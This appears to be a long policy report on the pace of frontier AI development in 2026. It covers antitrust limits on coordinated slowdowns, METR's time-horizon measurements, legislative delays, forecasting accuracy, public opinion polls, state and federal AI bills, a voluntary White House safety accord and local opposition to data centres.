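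The plaintiffs may struggle to show that public expressions of the same opinion amount to an agreement. Even so, the case makes it awkward for executives to tell each other in public that they would slow down if the others did. Clearer statements build more trust between them but also give more evidence to anyone who wants to sue them.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought the companies could begin without one. The industry's request seems to have been wider than Amodei's. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the administration accused them of trying to keep out competitors.

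Others were just as suspicious. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust shield. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

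Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, and one recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. Several favoured official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

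Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test results or security methods. It would not be enough for them to agree on a limit on how fast they develop AI, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could fully protect companies from these suits. A defensible exemption would name the limits that companies may agree on, exclude agreements about prices and customers, put a public agency in charge and expire after a fixed time.

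It would be simpler for Congress to impose a waiting period or a compute cap. Every company would have to obey it, and none would need an agreement with its rivals. This is also the best reply to Sacks. Companies are free to slow down alone, but the law discourages them from privately agreeing to share the burden.

### Who should set the pace

A binding law would also partly answer people who don't trust the companies. According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but serves to protect established companies from competitors.

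Karpf is more generous about Amodei's motives, and his criticism is more useful because it concerns the details. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and his main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic, he says, pay around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid that much by the industry's funders would hardly be independent, while those paid a fifth as much would soon apply for jobs at the company they were inspecting. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

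Amodei's reply is in effect his third principle, which would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so Anthropic couldn't throw them out. It doesn't settle how they should be paid. A law could do that by charging every frontier company a fee and having a public agency hire the evaluators and set their salaries. Until then, evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily can't make a company slow down, but they can report what they see, and a company that expelled them would attract attention.

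The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks Amodei asks for too little. Lifland supports the first three principles and likes waiting periods, but believes that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years of slowdown, not one or two. No American law can provide that much time if China continues at full speed. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the year of slowdown that a 15% compute cap might provide would use up all of it.

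The lead might shrink more slowly than that, because Chinese companies would have less to copy, but a lead of months still couldn't last for years. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown along the lines of the group's Plan A. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

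Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first, and because he believes that careful companies can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly about the second point. An American law could provide much of the time needed if a year or two of extra safety work is enough. But if the work takes a decade, even a perfectly enforced American law would not provide enough time, and the outcome would depend on what the Chinese government was willing to accept.

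## How fast capabilities, expert knowledge and law move

A slowdown helps only if researchers and lawmakers can make progress in the time it provides. AI companies release better models every few months, while recent AI laws have taken one to seven years to go from a first draft to a binding duty.

### How METR measures capabilities

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then gets six attempts at each task. It fails more often as the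 tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds 50% of the time. If *b* is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster, so it doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

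METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in 12 months (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings) and about a hundredfold in 24 months (6.7 doublings). If a legislature starts work on a bill when the best model has a time horizon of 27 hours, the best model a year later would have a horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. After two years the horizon would be 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work.

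The last number shouldn't be taken literally. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Unlike most projects that take people months, METR's tasks also didn't involve working with others, so it isn't clear what a 16-month time horizon would mean.

### Why a tenfold rise is not ten times the danger

The danger from a model depends on which tasks it can do, who can use it, what it tends to do unprompted and how well other people can defend themselves. A model could get ten times better at long programming jobs without getting any better at designing a virus. A small improvement in hacking, however, might turn a failed attack into a successful one.

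Time horizons don't measure usefulness very directly either. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warned that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. METR also put time horizons for visual computer tasks at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. One 2025 model had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

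Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises.

Models also do worse where success is hard to check. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

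The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most serious complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. As Naam discusses, some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and some from staff asking for things that no model could do. But he also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the tenfold rise in a year holds for tidy, checkable tasks but exaggerates progress in ordinary work.

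METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizon estimate for any single model. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but the true figure could plausibly have been from under 2 hours to over 20. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

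### Why the rate may change

In January METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the long run and about 131 days since 2023. The November figure is about 110 days. These differences look small, but they add up quickly:

| Doubling time | Rise in 12 months | Rise in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (long run) | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 7-fold | 48-fold |
| 110 days (November 2026) | 10-fold | 100-fold |
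| 55 days (if the pace doubled again) | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

The last row is hypothetical, but there are some signs of further acceleration. In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its main finding was that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). More than half of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research.

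OpenAI has also published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The recent rate is based on less than a year of models, and a model that predicts code better won't necessarily complete longer tasks.

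Progress could also slow down. Epoch AI, a research group, found in April that three of the four measures it examined had accelerated, but all three were mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, so companies can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right. Companies have greatly increased the compute they use for this training, but they can't keep increasing it at the same rate once it takes up much of their total. The method also may not work as well for tasks without clear answers.

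### From first text to binding duty

| Law | First text | Final approval | Duties begin | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 6 years 7 months or 7 years 3 months |
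| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, and its high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. Most of the duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to the dates in the table (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed the amendment only eight months before it took effect, so the EU can legislate quickly when it faces a deadline, at least to give companies more time.

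At METR's long-run rate, time horizons rose about 130-fold between the Commission's first proposal and the first binding duties. But the delay also let lawmakers add separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, which the 2021 text lacked. If the EU had finished within a year, the law would have left out the models that soon became widely used.

The two American laws are narrower, mainly requiring frontier companies to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, was quick partly because its author had already introduced a bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. Counted from that first bill, the law took 23 months. But its author added the main transparency duties to SB 53 only in July 2025, less than three months before the governor signed it.

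Much of the delay comes after a law is approved. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a year before its duties begin, a period in which AI time horizons would rise tenfold at the current rate. For high-risk uses in Europe, the wait after final approval accounts for more than half of the total delay. Legislators could shorten these waits far more easily than the debates, though companies and regulators need some of the time to prepare.

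### Amodei's argument and rules that outlast a model

Amodei argued in June 2026 that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought that even policymakers' new willingness to act was at least a year behind the technology. He accepted that governments are often right to be slow, since they have grave powers. He also defended his company's earlier caution, arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, and he now wanted binding ones.

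The main objection is that legislators don't have to rewrite the law for every new model. Congress, for example, gave an agency the power to set safety standards and certify aircraft, and the agency applies those standards to designs that didn't exist when the law passed. AI laws already work partly like this. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety report with each new frontier model, whatever the model can do. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. But California's technology department can only recommend new definitions for SB 53 each year, and the legislature has to enact them.

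Amodei's own proposal in June was a law of this type. It would require independent tests for four dangers in models above a compute threshold, and let the government block models that failed. He and his critics therefore disagree less than it seems. General rules still need an initial law to set them up, which is slow to pass, and Congress hasn't passed one.

Rules can also go out of date. A compute threshold misses a model that reaches the same ability with less compute, and a list of four dangers doesn't cover a fifth that emerges later. Agencies are slow too. According to Amodei, a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process.

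The effect of a slow regulator depends on whether companies need its approval before release. A drug company can't sell a medicine until the regulator approves it, so a slow review delays the company. If an AI company may release a model until a regulator objects, the public is exposed to the model's risks during the review. A slow agency can still keep up with a fast technology if approval must come first, because nothing reaches customers before the agency has finished. But the rule would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

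Proposals can become outdated within months. In June, Amodei wrote that governments shouldn't yet adopt measures stronger than testing and blocking models. By September, he was calling for companies to coordinate how fast they advance frontier AI.

### How well experts foresaw the pace

Legislators can compensate for slow procedures by starting early, if somebody tells them in time what is coming. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most of them, included his own misses:

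| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
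| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from a survey in December 2024, was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given only a 7% chance that such a result would come by the end of 2027.

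The heads of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. This is awkward for governments, because these executives also gain the most from being believed. An official could reasonably have discounted their forecasts on those grounds.

Experts sometimes keep pace with AI, despite Todd's scores. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found the median forecast mostly accurate. For example, forecasters expected models to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

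Experts can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours and that the forecast felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is only a little above the January forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

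According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters for 2025 were about right on test scores but overestimated AI's salience, or how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. They expected public attention to catch up with AI sooner than it did.

### Reports and studies that arrive late

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to the assessments that climate scientists write for governments. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations back it. The experts finished writing the first edition in early December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did much better than earlier models on hard reasoning problems, and Bengio had to add a note about it.

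The experts soon decided that one report a year wasn't enough, so they published shorter updates in October and November 2025. They did so because important changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks, according to the abstract of the first update, carried by Mila. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave examples in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between January and August 2025, the longest time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, rose from about 5% at the start of the year to about 25%.

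More frequent reports shorten the delay, but they can't include evidence that researchers haven't yet gathered. By the time a study has been run, written up and published, the models it tested may be obsolete. In July 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. Its title specified "Early-2025 AI", and the programmers had mostly used models with time horizons of an hour or less. That November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of nearly five hours. Anyone who cited the trial at the end of the year as evidence about current AI was relying on results from models with perhaps a fifth of that time horizon.

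Even the people who measure AI full-time have trouble keeping up. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks were too easy to give reliable time horizons above 16 hours, and its harder set didn't appear until November. At the current rate, time horizons could have more than tripled in those six months. Harder tasks take a lot of work to prepare, because METR wants to know how long people take to do them. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for instance, takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

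Official reports can also give rates that are already out of date. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A reader who applied that figure to 2026 would have expected performance to nearly triple in a year. The institute and METR test different tasks, so both rates may be right, but a government that planned for the slower one would have badly underestimated progress in software.

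### Models that the public can't see

People outside the AI companies, including experts, mostly study released models. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. If a company uses new models internally for 3.6 months before releasing them, then at the current rate of growth the public is always debating a model with about half the time horizon of the one the company already has. Outsiders can't test a capability, protest about it or write laws for it if they don't know it exists. An unreleased model can also harm people who have never heard of it, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

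Publishing an assessment doesn't necessarily let readers check the evidence behind it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got unusually good access to Anthropic's internal information and gave the company the right to remove anything that wasn't public. The report states METR's main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about AI.

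Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its own pace of progress. Both have a point. Publishing research methods would help rivals go faster, which supporters of a slowdown don't want, but a company can reveal what its models can do, and how much they speed up its work, without explaining how it built them. For example, OpenAI's published prediction data include a model that it uses only internally.

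SB 53 fills part of the gap by requiring large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law keeps those summaries confidential, so they may help officials notice a danger but don't inform public debate.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society has longer than these rates suggest, because AI changes little until people use it. Surveys of businesses and workers partly support them. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16%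 use it every day. Daily use is growing much more slowly than time horizons. If it doubled as fast as they do, every employee would be using AI daily within ten months.

Use is also shallow. Todd reports that people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025. That is a small share, though more than the 4% most forecasters expected. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on total output or employment so far, as most forecasters expected.

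So governments probably have years to prepare for AI's effects on most jobs. But slow adoption can still have sudden effects. An insurance company that takes two years to approve an AI tool can then install the latest model, whose time horizon might be a hundred times longer than that of the best model available when the discussions began. Narayanan would reply that reorganising the work takes most of the time, whichever model the company buys. That is plausible for an insurer, but less so for a business that already does everything through software.

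Averages also obscure what happens at the companies that matter most for the pace of AI. Anthropic's models already write most of its code, and METR thinks they probably account for most of the company's recent acceleration. No hospital board or licensing body slows adoption inside an AI company, and staff can use a new model the day they finish training it. A legislature could have ten years to work out rules for AI in insurance offices, but only a few months to decide how much of their research AI companies may leave to their models.

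## Whether public concern changes decisions

Legislatures can move faster than usual when voters demand it, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, even though most Americans are worried about AI and want the government to do more about it. State legislatures, local councils and the companies themselves have all responded in some way, so concern changes some decisions. Whether it changes a particular decision depends largely on who makes that decision and on what worried people are prepared to do.

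### What Americans think of the pace

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. They found that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% thought it was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

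Other pollsters get similar answers. Pew Research Center's February survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, included a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. The share who said "too quickly" was still 63%, but only 19% said "about right" and 2% "too slowly". The surveys were seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that people without a firm view tend to choose "about right" or "too slowly" when they can't answer "not sure".

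*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that pattern in all of them. It also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

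The parties may be moving apart on AI. In a poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September poll the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 22. The two organisations recruit their respondents differently, which could explain part of the change. But Trump spent much of September arguing against a slowdown, and he may have persuaded some Republicans.

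### China, jobs and growth

In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), so mentioning China didn't persuade most of them to favor speed. However, Fox News didn't tell them that the United States might lose its lead by being careful, as Johnson and Trump say it would.

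In the September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The need to compete with China, the most influential argument in Washington, is therefore much less persuasive to the public, though Republicans rate competition higher than Democrats do.

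Public opinion about AI is most lopsided on jobs. In a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, while 6% expected it to add jobs. Nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Many people evidently expect job losses without thinking that AI does more harm than good.

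People who fear for their jobs and people who fear losing control of AI may want different laws. A truck driver worried about self-driving trucks might be satisfied by a rule that keeps a human in the cab, but that rule wouldn't slow the training of frontier models. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was jobs, including his own. He also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

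These polls don't show what people would give up. Most adults in the September survey also rated economic growth as highly important, and nobody asked them to choose between growth and control. Support for a slowdown would probably fall if the question mentioned delayed medical treatments or smaller pensions, just as support for racing would probably fall if the question mentioned a risk of extinction. A politician who voted for a slowdown would have to defend the losses to people who had never agreed to them.

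### Why concern wins few votes

Asking people about the pace of AI shows their opinion of it but not how much it is otherwise on their minds, because the question itself brings up AI. To measure this salience, pollsters can ask an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, and count how many people mention AI.

Suppose that 64 of every 100 voters think AI is moving too fast, but only 2 of them would change their vote because of it. Another 8 think it is moving too slowly, and 3 of those work in the industry and would change their vote. A candidate who wants to win should then side with the 8. Opinion polls on the pace of AI would show the same results if 20 of the 64 would change their vote.

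Voters worried about AI also have no obvious party to vote for. In September, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error, while 39% trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by ScienceBlog, saw "real potential rewards to either party" if it could convince the public that it had the right approach. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey he was commenting on, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of those who expected AI to be very good for the country.

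### The midterm elections and the industry's money

AI came up in the 2026 campaign mostly through data centres. Fortune reported that they had become prominent in major races, and *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarised a report that the backlash against them was pushing candidates onto unfamiliar political ground. Voters can see data centres and may suspect them of raising electricity bills, but they can't see recursive self-improvement happening.

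In August 2025, ahead of the elections, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger regulation. Such funds can influence legislators even where their candidates lose. A legislator who has seen millions of dollars spent to defeat a colleague may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble, particularly if few voters would reward it.

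A month before the vote, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats did win, but the result is little evidence of what voters think about AI. An AP-NORC poll published on 1 October found that only 17% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, while 31% approved of his handling of AI. Voters had stronger reasons than AI to vote against Republicans, and they had not given Democrats a mandate to slow AI down.

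### State laws and attempts to override them

State legislators have done more than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI against opposition from parts of the industry. The July 2026 Illinois law goes furthest. It is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

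New York's RAISE Act shows that opposition can weaken a bill without defeating it. In November 2025 Leading the Future named Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly and was running for Congress, as its first target. The governor signed the bill the next month, but only after negotiating changes. These cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, though neither sum is large for a company with billions in revenue.

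Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to override them at the federal level. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026. The draft would override state AI laws, but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block dangerous models.

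The 2025 vote suggests that few senators will take powers from the states without offering something in return. The newer draft offers a lot in return, because a federal power to block models would be stronger than anything in the three state laws. But the states would lose their protections as soon as the law passed, and a president who disliked regulation might never use the new power. State lawmakers therefore have reason to distrust the exchange, even if they would welcome a single national rule.

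### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

By mid-September, senators from both parties had AI bills. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three. Kennedy, a Republican, wanted an emergency shut-off, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of the bills had a date for a vote. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats wanted House Speaker Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

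Kennedy then asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported on 17 September that the attempt had failed.

On 29 September the Democrat Mark Warner tried the same shortcut with a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, and the bill went no further. Warner vowed to keep pushing it but expected Congress to be away until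 after the elections on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

Cruz only denied Warner a shortcut that senators normally use for uncontroversial bills, so the episode doesn't show that one man overruled the public. Warner's bill was so new that it didn't yet have a number, and no vote showed whether a majority supported it. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, preferred a role for "independent judges", and wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He said he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill of his own with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

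Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Senator Warner said he hadn't spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act. If so, the Senate's problem was agreeing on a remedy and finding time to vote on it. Voters who think only that AI is moving too fast give senators little help with either, since the sponsors of every competing bill can claim their support.

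### The White House accord

While Warner was asking for his vote, Trump was hosting the industry. He and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name he had decided to give AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. They agreed that a company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

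1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it behaves during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

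The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

The arrangement resembles how banks manage risk, where one team runs the controls, others check them, and directors oversee everyone. But the accord has no equivalent of the government's bank supervisors, and it creates no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) pointed out that the accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Consumer-protection law might apply to a company that misled the public about its safeguards, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken such general commitments.

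| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Outside check on models | An auditor, apparently of the company's choice | The board, with access at least 45 days before release |
| After an incident | The company fixes the problem | The company must report it within 30 days, or 72 hours if it poses an imminent threat to national security |
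| Legal force | None | Binding standards |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When reporters asked why they should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Supporters can fairly say that the accord took effect at once, whereas Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028 and Congress had produced nothing.

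Critics thought the companies had promised too little. Newsweek's commentary called morality a poor way to regulate such a dangerous technology, and said it was perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked the Senate whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

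The four layers would be useful if companies took them seriously, especially the board committee, since directors can overrule a chief executive. But none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and the government responded by promising that the companies would supervise themselves while continuing at the same speed. A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

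### Local opposition to data centres

Public concern has had its most direct effect on the construction of data centres. A company that wants to build one usually needs planning permission, and often new power lines and a water supply. County boards and city councils decide much of this, so opponents don't need to persuade Congress. A few hundred angry residents can fill a council meeting or unseat a councillor.

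By March 2025, Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs, had counted $64 billion worth of American data center projects that local opposition had helped to block ($18 billion) or delay ($46 billion). It counted another $98 billion in the following three months. These figures predate the 2026 campaign, when the issue reached national politics.

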